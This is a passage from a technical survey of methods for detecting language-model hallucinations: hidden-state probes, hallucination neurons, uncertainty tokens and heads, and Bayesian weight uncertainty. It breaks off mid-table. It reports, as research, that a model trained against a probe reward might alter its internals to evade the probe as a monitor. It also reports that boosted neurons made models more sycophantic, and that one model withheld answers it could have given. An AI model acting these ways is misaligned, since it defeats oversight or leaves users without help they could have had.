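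A human annotator agreed with 84% of the labels in a sample of 50. In a second check, the researchers planted 904 errors in passages based on Wikipedia. The labeling system found 80.6% of them but also marked 15.8% of the unchanged entities as errors. The researchers scored the probes against this system's labels, so some apparent false alarms may be real errors that the labels missed, and some apparent hits may be correct text that was mislabeled.

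**Training.** The probe reads a layer about 95% of the way through the model. Its training has to deal with the fact that an entity can be longer than the mistake in it. In "born in 2002", only the last digits may be wrong. The loss therefore has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}=(1-\omega)\sum_{\text{tokens}}w_i\,\mathrm{BCE}(y_i,p_i)+\omega\sum_{\text{entities}}\mathrm{BCE}\bigl(y_s,\max_{i\in s}p_i\bigr)$$

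BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is small when a score is close to its label, $y$, which is 1 for a hallucination and 0 otherwise. The weight $w_i$ is 10 for tokens inside an entity and 1 elsewhere. During training, $\omega$ rises from 0 to 1, which shifts the emphasis from every token to the highest-scoring token in each entity. Suppose the tokens of "born in 2002" score 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. The second part of the loss uses only the highest score, 0.9, so it is 0.11 if the date is false and 2.30 if the date is true.

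The team trained a second type of probe together with LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights inserted into the model's layers. These adapters make errors easier to detect, but they can also change what the model writes. A penalty for changes to the token probabilities kept these changes very small, and the probe still had an AUROC of 0.89 for Llama 3.1 8B.

**Results.** For Llama 3.3 70B, the table gives the AUROC and, in brackets, the share of errors caught at a false alarm rate of 10%.

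| Test | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 (39%) | 0.87 (65%) | 0.90 (72%) |
| Long medical answers | 0.60 (26%) | 0.87 (65%) | 0.91 (71%) |
| Trivia | 0.81 (55%) | 0.95 (86%) | 0.98 (95%) |
| Mathematics | 0.79 (40%) | 0.86 (69%) | 0.88 (65%) |

The two long-answer tests put semantic entropy at a disadvantage. The researchers sampled ten continuations from the point just before each entity, but disagreement among these is a poor sign of error. After "She won the", for example, the continuations could name ten different prizes that she really did win. The trivia test inflates every method's score, because it kept only questions that the model had answered correctly in all five attempts or wrongly in all five.

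Probes have a clear advantage in long text, but with the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the linear probe had no clear advantage on short answers. On trivia, the entropy of the next-token probabilities, which requires no training, scored 0.94, and the probe scored 0.92. On mathematics, semantic entropy and the linear probe both scored about 0.85.

### What carries over to new tasks and other models

The probes in these tests were not trained on medical dialogues or mathematics. For mathematics, the researchers gave each solution the score of its highest-scoring token. The mathematics result is more surprising than the medical one, since a wrong solution may not contain a false name or date. The probes transferred better than those Orgad and colleagues tested, perhaps because the training set was larger and more varied, with about 25,000 answers from five models.

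Training on long answers was important to this success. On trivia, probes trained only on long answers scored less than 0.05 AUROC below probes trained on trivia. But on long answers, the trivia-trained probes scored about 0.10 below those trained on long answers, however many training examples they had. This is a practical obstacle because short questions with known answers are much easier to label.

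Obeso and colleagues then had each of five models read text written by the others. The probes' AUROC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on the model's own text. The researchers take this as evidence that the probes detect features of factuality that different models share.

It also complicates the idea that a probe reveals a model's hidden doubt. When one model reads another's answer, a probe that uses only the reading model's hidden states still finds most of the errors it would find in that model's own writing. Much of the signal must therefore come from things that can be detected by reading the text, such as a conflict with the reading model's knowledge or a citation that looks invented. Probes on larger models did better, as expected if that knowledge matters.

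When a model is writing its own text, the warning comes during the error, because a token gets its score only after the model has chosen it. Half of the labeled entities were at most 5 tokens long, and 90% were at most 13. Software that held back the latest dozen or so tokens could therefore mark or remove most false entities before a reader saw them.

### Neurons associated with hallucination

A probe on a whole hidden state can predict errors without showing which parts of the model are involved. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for individual MLP neurons that predict errors. They measured how much each neuron contributed to its layer's output at the answer tokens in right and wrong responses to trivia questions. They then trained a linear probe on these measurements with an L1 penalty, which adds the absolute size of the weights to the loss and so pushes most weights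 to exactly zero. The neurons with positive weights are the H-Neurons.

These neurons were rare, between 1 and 35 in every 100,000. In six models, classifiers built from them correctly judged 70% to 84% of trivia answers, compared with 56% to 68% for classifiers built from the same number of random neurons. The classifiers that used the selected neurons also worked on biomedical questions, where they were 66% to 76% accurate.

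Accuracy on questions about invented things, such as the maker of a nonexistent medicine, varied widely between models. It was 96.7% for Llama 3.3 70B but 43.1% for Llama 3.1 8B, below the 50.6% achieved with random neurons. For Mistral 7B it was 91.1%, but accuracy with random neurons was 80.9%, so that test may have been easy.

Gao and colleagues also multiplied the neurons' activity by factors from 0 to 3. Higher activity generally made the models more likely to accept a false premise, follow a misleading passage, give up a right answer when the user objected, and comply with harmful requests. The researchers conclude that the neurons reflect a general tendency to go along with the user, which would make hallucination one of several effects of that tendency. The same neurons also predicted hallucinations in the base models, so the tendency seems to develop before post-training.

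*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, September 2026), a re-test, supports the prediction result but not the idea that these particular neurons are special. It repeated the procedure on two models with 4 billion parameters, keeping only questions that a model got right all ten times or wrong all ten times. With 2 to 9 neurons out of 348,160, the AUROC ranged from 0.61 on Google searches to 0.97 on biomedical questions.

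However, 19 of the 22 neurons selected in one of the models were strongly correlated with neurons that the method had left out. When two neurons rise and fall together, either one is enough for a probe, and small chance differences in the data determine which one keeps its weight. When the researchers redrew the training examples at random, the selection changed considerably. No neuron was selected for all three question sets.

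Switching off the H-Neurons slightly lowered accuracy on trivia, from 49.6% to 47.2%. Switching off random neurons in the same layers lowered it to 48.2%. Cavus and colleagues treat the drop as confirmation that H-Neurons have a causal role. But if these neurons caused hallucinations, switching them off should have raised accuracy, unless the model began refusing questions it could answer, which the grader would have counted as wrong. The experiment gives no reason to think that removing H-Neurons would make a model more accurate.

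### Attention as a signal

Van Dijk's detector uses the attention heads instead of the hidden states. For each head, it measures how far the head's attention is from an even spread over the $T$ available tokens:

$$D=\log T-H(P)$$

$H(P)$ is the entropy of the head's attention. With four tokens, a head that spreads its attention evenly has a $D$ of 0, and one that puts all of it on a single token has a $D$ of $\ln 4$, or about 1.39. The detector averages $D$ over the answer's tokens to get one number per head, then combines these numbers with a linear probe that has an L1 penalty.

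In three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, the AUROC was 0.84 to 0.85 on trivia, 0.78 to 0.80 on questions that combine facts, and 0.77 to 0.95 on school mathematics. On trivia, the method did slightly worse than an existing hidden-state probe (0.835 against 0.850). Van Dijk trained and tested each probe on the same question set, so these figures are little evidence of how well the probes would work on other question sets.

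Attention to the prompt alone gave an AUROC of 0.77 in one model, and attention during the answer gave 0.87. These are close to the figures Orgad and colleagues got from hidden states on trivia, which suggests that a fair part of the signal is present before the model starts to answer.

The result is harder to interpret than the simple formula suggests. The most extreme concentrations of attention were more common in wrong answers, although a model that lacks a fact might be expected to spread its attention widely. No head was important on all four question sets, and removing the 50 most heavily weighted heads slightly improved the score. Van Dijk therefore presents the method as a predictor, not as an explanation of how models represent uncertainty.

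### Detecting wrong programs

Programs are a useful test because running them against a set of checks settles whether they work, with no need for a human or a search engine to judge. Klassert (2026), in *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*, a master's thesis, counts any program that fails to run or doesn't do what the prompt asked as a hallucination. It trained probes on the final hidden layer of four recent open models. These probes were small decision-tree ensembles, which did about as well as small neural networks. On LiveCodeBench, a set of algorithmic problems, the AUROC depended on where the probe looked:

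| Model | First token of response | First token of code | Last token of code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

Most of the signal was therefore available before the model had written any of the program, probably because the hidden state reflects how hard the problem is. In the Qwen3-Coder data, programs for easy problems made up 43% of all programs but only 11% of the faulty ones. A probe that just recognized hard problems would score well without detecting anything about a particular program.

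On BigCodeBench, whose tasks require software libraries and are closer to everyday programming, the best scores were only 0.64 to 0.73 when the prompt was a short instruction. Feeding the hidden states of the whole program to a more complex probe did not consistently improve scores on either benchmark.

Klassert also tried to find the faulty lines. A second model repaired each wrong program, and the lines that differed from the repaired version counted as faulty. Among programs already known to be wrong, the three highest-scoring lines included a faulty one 81% of the time in the best setting. The more lines are faulty, the more often random picks would do the same. In the wrong programs from Qwen3-Coder, 42% of the lines were labeled faulty, so three random lines would include a faulty one about 80% of the time if the faults were evenly spread. For GPT-OSS-20B, 17% of the lines were labeled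 faulty, which lowers that chance to about 43%.

### Using a probe as a training reward

A cheap probe can do more than monitor a finished model. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used probes to supply the reward in reinforcement learning. The team works at Goodfire, a company that specializes in interpreting models' internals, and applied the method to Gemma 3 12B:

1. One probe finds the factual claims in the model's long answers, and a second estimates whether each is false. The training labels came from Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search.
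2. When the second probe's score is high enough, the model sees its claim again in a separate context and must maintain, retract or correct it.
3. Two further probes score the retraction or correction, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely.

Computing the rewards over the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800. The researchers estimate that having Gemini check every response would have cost about $344,000.

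The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Most of that reduction came from corrections made while the system runs. The corrections themselves accounted for 13 points, and inserting them into the answer accounted for another 35 by making the model more careful in the text that followed. The trained model on its own hallucinated 10% less than the original, and not simply by being vaguer, since it made as many claims. Its MMLU score fell from 69.2% to 67.2%, and its scores on other standard tests changed little.

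A model rewarded by a probe might learn to keep making false statements but change its hidden states so that the probe no longer detects them. This would also make the probe useless as a monitor. Prasad and colleagues guard against this by running the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model, which processes the trained model's text. Changes to the trained model's hidden states therefore can't affect the reward unless they change the text. The trained model could still learn to write false corrections that the probes score as correct.

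The researchers found no sign of this in 360 training steps, but they say that more training could change the result. Corrections succeeded about as often whether the probes used the frozen copy or the trained model, so the training does not seem to have damaged the probes. A weakness of the evaluation is that Gemini both labeled the probes' training data and counted the final errors. If the model had learned to make errors that Gemini doesn't recognize, the count would not have included them. The team did check a sample of the labels by hand.

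Other work suggests that training design matters a great deal. In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, a Stanford student project, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) trained a half-billion-parameter model on arithmetic puzzles. A linear probe identified correct solutions almost perfectly, but adding the probe to the reward made the model's performance collapse. A forum post, *goodfire and training on interpretability*, makes the general objection that optimizing against any tool for reading a model's internals eventually degrades the tool.

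### What a false alarm costs

In the earlier example of 1,000 claims, 50 of them false, a detector with a false alarm rate of 10% flags 95 true ones. If it catches 80% of the false ones, or 40, it flags 135 claims in all, and only 30% of its warnings are right. In general, if a share $\pi$ of claims is false, the detector catches a share $r$ of them and its false alarm rate is $f$, then

$$\text{share of warnings that are right}=\frac{\pi r}{\pi r+(1-\pi)f}$$

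The same detector gives very different results for models with different error rates:

| False claims per 1,000 | Caught | True claims flagged | Warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 160 | 80 | 67% |
| 50 | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| 10 | 8 | 99 | 7% |

As models make fewer false claims, a detector has to improve for its warnings to stay equally trustworthy. With 50 false claims per 1,000, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 4% for half of the warnings to be right.

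The share of a monitor's flags that are right depends on how often the model errs, so published results may not carry over to other prompts. Prasad and colleagues report that 85% of their monitor's flags were right and that it caught 56% of hallucinations, but Gemma was answering prompts that tend to produce many errors. If 30% of its claims had been false, for example, those figures would mean that the monitor wrongly flagged about 4% of true claims. If only 5% of claims were false, 41% of the same monitor's flags would be right.

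When software highlights doubtful text, each false alarm takes up some of the reader's attention. Gemma's answers contained about 63 checkable claims each. With 5% of them false, the detector in the first example would highlight about six true claims and two or three false ones in every answer. A reader who checked a few highlighted claims and found them all true might start to ignore the rest. The highlights would still be informative, since 30% of highlighted claims would be false compared with about 1% of unmarked ones, but readers would have to treat a highlight as a suggestion about where to check first.

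False alarms matter less if a flag triggers a web search, because a search that confirms a true claim uses only time and money. The system would run 135 searches instead of 1,000. Searches can also be wrong. If they were as accurate as the labeling system of Obeso and colleagues was on planted errors, they would catch about 32 of the 40 flagged false claims but also reject about 15 of the 95 flagged true ones. The answers would then contain 18 false claims instead of 50, and 15 correct claims would be removed or changed.

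The most drastic response to a warning is to stop the answer. Obeso and colleagues tested this with Llama 3.3 70B on SimpleQA, replacing the reply with "I don't know" as soon as any token's score passed a threshold. Without the monitor, the model attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. A stricter threshold made the remaining answers more accurate, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully also removed about half of the correct answers, which the researchers consider impractical for real use.

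## Models given a separate output for uncertainty

An ordinary model has no output reserved for uncertainty, so a probe has to estimate it from numbers the model computes for another purpose. Researchers have tried to create such an output by adding a special token to the vocabulary, attaching a small network that scores each claim, or giving each weight (one of the model's internal numbers) a range of values instead of a single one.

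### Why ordinary output has no place for missing knowledge

The last step in a language model turns the logits, one for each token in the vocabulary, into probabilities. The formula is called softmax:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$. The probabilities of all the tokens always add up to 1, however little the model has learned about the question. If it has never seen a painter's birth year, the probability still goes to various years or to the first word of a phrase such as "I don't know". The model usually produces such a phrase only if post-training has taught it to abstain in words.

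Softmax also discards information about the size of the logits. *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Logits* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that logits of 20 and 18 give the same probabilities, 0.88 and 0.12, as logits of 30 and 28, because only the difference matters. A model trained on a question three times, with three different answers, can therefore end up with the same probabilities as one trained on it 3,000 times with the same three answers.

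When Llama 2 was asked to name a US president, it gave the most probable name, "Barack", a probability of only 0.377, because many other names would also have been right. When it was asked about the future of the universe, it gave a very high probability to the one hypothesis it had learned. Probability alone makes the answer about the president look less reliable.

Ma and colleagues propose to read the logits before softmax and to treat them as amounts of evidence. For the $K$ highest logits, their measure of missing knowledge is

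$$\mathrm{EU}=\frac{K}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}(z_k+1)}$$

With two tokens, logits of 20 and 18 give an uncertainty of 0.050, and logits of 30 and 28 give 0.033, so the second model counts as better informed. The method's weakness is that ordinary training scores only the probabilities, which are the same for both pairs, so the loss is the same too. Ma and colleagues argue that training still limits the size of the logits, but the loss doesn't push the model to produce larger logits for well-known facts.

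### A token that means "I don't know"

In *I Don't Know*, Cohen, Dobler and colleagues (2024) added one token, IDK, to a model's vocabulary to represent missing knowledge. They then continued pretraining the model on ordinary text with a changed objective, so nobody had to label questions as known or unknown.

In ordinary pretraining, the target is 1 for the token that actually comes next and 0 for every other token. IDK-tuning moves part of the target to the IDK token whenever the model's top choice is wrong:

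$$\text{target}=(1-\lambda)\,\mathbf{y}+\lambda\,\mathbf{1}_{\text{IDK}},\qquad \lambda=\Pi\left(1-\frac{p(\text{right token})}{\max_i p_i}\right)$$

Here $\mathbf{y}$ is the ordinary target, $\mathbf{1}_{\text{IDK}}$ is a target that puts all probability on the IDK token, and $\lambda$ is the uncertainty factor. $\Pi$ caps the share of the target probability that can move to the IDK token, and Cohen and colleagues set it to one half. If the model's top choice is right, $\lambda$ is 0 and training adds a penalty, $-\log(1-p(\text{IDK}))$, for any probability the model puts on the IDK token.

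Suppose the training text says that the mother of Afonso II was Dulce, and treat each name as one token. The model gives "Urraca" 0.60 and "Dulce" 0.15, so

$$\lambda=0.5\times\left(1-\frac{0.15}{0.60}\right)=0.375$$

If $\lambda$ is fixed and training changes the logits directly with a step size of 1, one update moves each logit by its target minus its current probability.

| Token | Probability before | Target | Change in logit | Probability after |
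|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urraca | 0.60 | 0 | −0.60 | 0.40 |
| Dulce | 0.15 | 0.625 | +0.475 | 0.29 |
| IDK | 0.01 | 0.375 | +0.365 | 0.02 |
| Thousands of others | 0.24 | 0 | close to 0 each | 0.29 |

Real training adjusts the weights in much smaller steps, but in the same direction. The ordinary target would have raised the logit for "Dulce" by 0.85, so the modified target teaches the fact more weakly.

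The cap keeps the IDK token's target probability from exceeding the right token's. IDK can still become the model's top prediction, because it is the same token in every sentence while the right token changes. Suppose the model cannot distinguish between ten sentences about obscure painters, each with a different birth year, and each target gives 0.7 to the right year and 0.3 to IDK. The average target is then 0.07 for each year and 0.3 for IDK.

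The "uncertainty factor" $\lambda$ depends on how low the right token's probability is relative to the top token's. The name is therefore misleading, as is Cohen and colleagues' description of $\lambda$ as larger the more uncertain the model is. If the right year has a probability of 0.10 and the top year 0.12, the model is very unsure, but $\lambda$ is only 0.08. If the right token has a probability of 0.01 and a wrong one 0.95, $\lambda$ is 0.49. Training therefore pushes the model toward IDK most strongly when it is confidently wrong, which is useful for catching hallucinations.

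### What the token gained and what it cost

The researchers tuned Mistral 7B on about a billion tokens and tested it on sentences with a missing fact. They measured precision, the share of attempted completions that were right, and recall, the share of all sentences that the model completed correctly. Before tuning, both equal the model's accuracy because it always attempts an answer. The figures below are percentages, and the wrong-answer figures after tuning are derived from precision and recall.

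| Test set | Right before (precision and recall) | Recall after | Precision after | Wrong before | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google-RE | 48.1 | 40.6 | 71.1 | 51.9 | 16.5 |
| T-REx | 71.2 | 65.5 | 88.5 | 28.8 | 8.5 |
| SQuAD | 45.8 | 44.3 | 72.0 | 54.2 | 17.2 |
| TriviaQA | 52.0 | 52.0 | 72.5 | 48.0 | 19.7 |
| PopQA | 35.5 | 20.5 | 78.1 | 64.5 | 5.7 |

Wrong answers fell by more than half on every dataset. Cohen and colleagues call the loss of recall small, which is fair for SQuAD and TriviaQA. On PopQA, which has many obscure facts, the model lost 42% of the right answers it had given before. Training the same model on the same text with the ordinary objective barely changed its accuracy, so the gain in precision did not come from new knowledge.

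A method based on repeated sampling came close to the IDK token's results without retraining. It abstained unless more than half of the sampled answers had the same meaning. Its recall was similar, and its precision was only 0.5 to 4 points lower on four of the datasets, though 9.4 points lower on PopQA. The IDK token's advantage is that it needs only one pass at the time of use.

The IDK token is less suited to long text. IDK-tuning applies to every word of the training text, and many words are hard to predict for reasons unrelated to missing facts, such as the writer's choice among several true details. When Cohen and colleagues tested summaries, they set the software to ignore the IDK token because it was so likely to appear. They suggest applying IDK-tuning only to tokens such as names, but did not test this.

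Without the cap and the penalty, models learned during training to predict IDK almost everywhere. Even with both, the two smallest Pythia models (70 and 160 million parameters) lost much of their general ability. Their initial probability for the new token was so low that the computer rounded it to zero, which made the training loss enormous.

The researchers examined 200 outputs in which the tuned Mistral model did not give the right answer. In 68.5% of them, it gave the same wrong answer as before tuning. In 16%, it abstained in words such as "unknown", and in 9%, it gave a wrong answer to a question the original model had answered correctly. In the rest, it gave a new wrong answer to a question the original model had also got wrong.

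*Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty* (2025) found that IDK-tuning also made it easier to predict from a model's internal activity whether an answer was correct. The tuning may therefore help a probe even when the model doesn't write the IDK token.

*What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) describes a newer method that puts a similar token at the end of the answer by default. The reader gets both an answer and a mark of doubt, much like a hedge, but sees the warning only after the false claim. The paper compares this method with the earlier R-Tuning, which marked the largest share of wrong answers, mostly because it used the token too often.

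### A small network that scores each claim

An uncertainty head is a small network added to a language model without changing the model's vocabulary or weights. In *A Head to Predict and a Head to Question*, Shelmanov, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025) train such a head to take the model's computation as input and give each factual claim a score between 0 and 1, where a high score means the claim is probably false. Unlike the simple probes described earlier, the head processes the tokens together, so how it evaluates one word can depend on the others.

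For each token of the answer, the head receives two kinds of input. One is how much attention every attention head in the model pays to the few tokens just before it. Mistral 7B has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each, so looking back two tokens gives 2,048 numbers. The other is the logarithms of the highest next-token probabilities. The head then works as follows:

1. A first network compresses these numbers into a shorter list for each token.
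2. The head adds a marker that shows whether the token belongs to the claim in question.
3. Several transformer layers, of the same general type as the model's own, combine information across the tokens.
4. The head averages the results over the claim's tokens, and a two-layer classifier turns the average into a score.

To train the head for Mistral, the researchers had the model write biographies in response to 3,300 prompts. GPT-4o split the text into claims and labeled each one as supported, unsupported or too general to judge, at a cost of about $100. Training adjusts only the head's roughly 10 million parameters, so the model's answers stay the same. *Gaokerena* (2026), which reuses the design for small Persian medical models, adds that tokens outside any claim don't count in the training loss.

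The researchers scored the heads by PR-AUC, the area under a curve that plots precision against recall. Precision is the share of flagged claims that are false, and recall is the share of false claims that are flagged. Random scores give a PR-AUC equal to the share of false claims, so the table's first column also shows how often the model was wrong. The middle columns give the scores of the best competing untrained and trained methods on each set.

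| Test | Random | Best untrained | Best other trained | Uncertainty head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, biographies | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Mistral, cities | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Mistral, movies | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| Mistral, books | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Mistral, landmarks | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| Gemma, English biographies | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.46 |
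| Gemma, Russian biographies | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Gemma, Chinese biographies | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Gemma, German biographies | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.44 |

Both heads were trained only on English biographies, so they did transfer to other subjects and languages. However, the subjects were all encyclopedic, and the prompts asked about famous examples. Gemma also made far more false claims in Russian than in English, which raises any method's score, so the head's score of 0.58 in Russian doesn't mean it worked better there.

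A score of 0.40 on books means that, averaged over thresholds, about 40% of flagged claims were false. This is nearly four times the rate from flagging at random, but most warnings would still be mistaken. GPT-4o also labeled the test claims, so the results measure agreement with its labels, including the wrong ones. Like AUROC, PR-AUC does not measure calibration.

Adding hidden states to the head's inputs made its predictions worse. On a validation set of biographies, the PR-AUC was 0.642 with attention and probabilities, 0.589 with hidden states added, and 0.582 with hidden states alone. Heads using hidden states began to memorize the training examples after one to three passes through the data. The large probe studies got good results from hidden states, so the worse results here may be due to the smaller and less varied training set.

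The head added 5% to the computing time in a test on 800 texts, not counting the separate step that picks out the claims. It scores each claim once the claim is complete. The researchers also released heads that score tokens directly, which could give a warning earlier.

Averaging over a claim can hide where an error lies. *ChainUQ* (2026) criticizes most trained heads, including this one, for mixing the final conclusion with the reasoning that supports it. If an answer contains many sound steps and one wrong conclusion, a pooled score can make the answer look more reliable than it is.

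### A range of values for every weight

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights, where an ordinary network has a single number for each weight. The distribution describes all the versions of the network that fit the training data reasonably well. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) explains that such a network makes a prediction by drawing several sets of weights, running the input through the network with each set, and averaging the outputs.

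$$p(y\mid x)\approx\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}p(y\mid x,\mathbf{w}_k)$$

The epistemic part of the entropy formula given earlier then measures how much the sampled networks disagree. It is the entropy of their averaged prediction minus the average entropy of their individual predictions. In these invented cases, two networks choose between "Urraca" and "Dulce", and the first two columns give the probability each network assigns to "Urraca".

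| Case | Network 1 | Network 2 | Entropy of average | Average entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing fact | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| Ambiguous question | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Firmly learned falsehood | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0 |

The most direct way to get several networks is to train each one separately, but this takes too much compute for large language models. Lighter methods vary a small part of one trained model. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) puts the distribution only on LoRA adapters. Training takes about 1.2 times as long as with ordinary adapters, and a prediction takes about 1.5 times as much compute with two samples and 2.8 times with four. *TokUR* (2025) adds random noise to the weights without extra training, then measures the disagreement at each token.

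Park, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation for Large Language Models via Knowledge Distillation*, tested the TokUR approach with Llama 3.1 8B on school mathematics. Disagreement among three noisy copies of the model detected wrong solutions with an AUROC of 0.782. To save computation, the researchers replaced the copies with six small "draft" models trained to imitate them. Drafts with 1 billion parameters reached 0.778 with 58% of the computation, and drafts with 3 billion reached 0.784.

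The special training matters less than these figures suggest, since 3-billion-parameter drafts scored 0.785 without it. Training brought the drafts' disagreement closer to that of the noisy copies, but this did not help find errors. The researchers also chose the noise themselves instead of deriving it from the training data, so the copies may not represent the versions of the model that are consistent with that data.

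### The Edeling-Coveney method

*Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces* (Edeling and Coveney, October 2026) proposed a way to derive the distribution from the data without retraining the network. The method starts with the trained weights and places a bell curve around them, a technique known as the Laplace approximation. The curve's width depends on how sharply the training loss rises when the weights move. It is narrow in directions where a small change makes the predictions much worse, because the data constrains the weights tightly there, and wide in directions where the change makes little difference.

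Storing all this information takes a table with as many rows and columns as there are weights, or a trillion entries for a network with a million weights. Edeling and Coveney keep only the few directions in which the loss curves most. An iterative algorithm finds them by measuring the curvature along trial directions, which takes one forward and one backward pass for each training example used, and never builds the table. In direction $j$, the spread of the weights is

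$$v_j=\frac{1}{\beta c_j+1/v_0}$$

where $c_j$ is the curvature of the average loss, $v_0$ is the spread before seeing any data and $\beta$ is the weight given to the data. Software can then draw random weights along these directions and run the full network with each set.

The main finding is that the standard Bayesian choice of $\beta$ in classification, the number of training examples, makes the main directions so narrow that the network looks almost certain. Realistic error ranges then require adding many minor directions. Edeling and Coveney's alternative is to set $\beta$ to 1. With $c_j=2$, $v_0=1$ and 1,000 examples, the standard choice gives a spread of 0.0005 and the alternative gives 0.33.

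They tried the method on three networks:

- For a noisy curve, with 2,701 weights and 50 data points, two directions were enough for the 90% ranges to contain at least 90% of held-out points. The standard choice needed 31.
- For the strength of concrete, with about a million weights, three directions were enough. With the standard choice, 50 directions covered only about 60% of the points.
- For a generator that writes molecules as strings of chemical symbols, with about 1.6 million weights, the alternative damaged the output. The original network produced 8,692 valid molecules in 10,000 attempts. With one, two and three directions, the number fell to 6,863, 5,279 and 4,435.

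The molecule generator is the most relevant example for chatbots because it also writes one token at a time. A small change in the weights can alter an early token, which then affects everything after it. The standard choice of $\beta$ kept the molecules valid but hardly changed the output. Edeling and Coveney note that the generator was already reasonably calibrated, so they expected no improvement and used it only to study how sensitive the output is.

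The two successes also need some caution, because the researchers chose the number of directions on the same held-out points for which they report coverage. The results therefore don't show how the ranges would do on fresh data. With the alternative $\beta$, the ranges for the noisy curve barely changed when the data grew from 50 to 1,000 points, whereas a measure of missing knowledge would normally shrink. These ranges are closer to a measure of how sensitive the predictions are to the weights, scaled to match past errors.

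Edeling and Coveney leave fine-tuned language models to future work. Highfield, a science writer who has co-authored with Coveney, writes in *How Science Works* (2026) that nobody has yet shown that the method detects hallucinations in a chatbot. The largest network used to test the method is about 5,000 times smaller than the 8-billion-parameter model that Park and colleagues perturbed.

### What each design needs, and how it fails

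| | IDK token | Uncertainty head | Weight uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it needs | Further pretraining of the whole model | Labeled claims and a small added network | Several passes for each answer |
| What the number means | How often the top word was wrong in similar training text | How much a claim resembles those labeled unsupported | How far different versions of the network disagree |
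| When it arrives | In place of the next word | Once the claim is complete, or at each token | At each token, after several passes |

Each design fails in a different way when a model has firmly learned a falsehood. If the training text repeats the falsehood, IDK-tuning treats the false token as correct, so $\lambda$ is 0 and training penalizes any probability on the IDK token. If the text is correct and the model is wrong, training pushes the model strongly toward the IDK token, but only for the kinds of sentence that appear in the tuning data.

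Weight uncertainty fails to reveal an error when every sampled network has learned the same false pattern, as in the last row of the Urraca table. The Laplace approximation is especially prone to this problem because it considers only weights close to those of one trained network. Separately trained networks might disagree more, but not if they all learned the error from the same text.

An uncertainty head has the best chance in principle of catching confident errors, since its labels come from outside the model. It can learn that some confident claims are false if they leave a trace in the model's attention or probabilities. *The Alignment Paradox* gives some evidence of such a trace. Among answers with a probability of at least 0.95, agreement between repeated answers barely separated right from wrong, with an AUROC of 0.535 for Mistral 7B and 0.516 for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model.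 The entropy of the final probabilities, which includes the small amounts left on other tokens, scored 0.686 and 0.732. An uncertainty head receives some of those small probabilities, but Shelmanov and colleagues did not test theirs separately on confident errors. They acknowledge that a head can't help when the model has learned misinformation in training.

None of these studies tested its design on a current leading model. Cohen and colleagues used models with up to 7 billion parameters, and the uncertainty heads were tested on models with 7 to 9 billion. Outsiders could not run such tests on commercial models, because all three designs require access to the weights or the internal computation.

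Outsiders can offer "I don't know" as an option in the prompt. *FinCutBench* (2026) did this with 1,800 multiple-choice questions about finance from January to September 2026. GPT-6 Astra chose "I don't know" 96.4% of the time and was right in 98.4% of the remaining cases. Its precision was far higher than the IDK token's, but it lost almost all of its recall, answering only 3.5% of all the questions correctly. When it had to pick one of the four answers, it got 53.8% right. If it guessed at random whenever it lacked the answer, it would have had the answer to about 38% of the questions, so it probably withheld many answers that it could have given correctly.

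## Models that compute through named concepts

An uncertainty head or an IDK token adds a signal of doubt to a model whose other computation remains hard to read. Developers can instead build a model so that people can read part of its computation. Such a model scores each candidate word using concepts with ordinary names, such as "medieval royalty", and software can list how much each concept contributed to the score. People might detect false statements better from this list than from a probe on an ordinary model, but the list might also look sensible when the statement is false.

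### From hidden states to named concepts

A concept bottleneck is a layer that turns a hidden state into scores for named concepts. The model computes its output from these scores. Developers choose the names first and train the model to match them, whereas researchers who extract features from a finished model have to work out afterwards what each one means.

Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025), in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, give the contribution of concept $i$ to the logit of token $y$ as

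$$C(i,y)=k_i\,(K_i\cdot W_y)$$

Here $k_i$ is the concept's score, between 0 and 1. $K_i$ is a list of numbers the model learned for the concept, and $W_y$ is the token's list of weights in the output layer. The product of $K_i$ and $W_y$ measures how strongly the concept favors the token. No set of named concepts covers everything a text may need, so language models of this kind usually have an unnamed channel that also contributes to the logit.

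Suppose a model with three named concepts is about to name the mother of Afonso II. The numbers in this example are invented, and each name counts as one token.

| Source | Score | Favors "Urraca" by | Contribution | Favors "Dulce" by | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medieval royalty | 0.9 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 3.6 |
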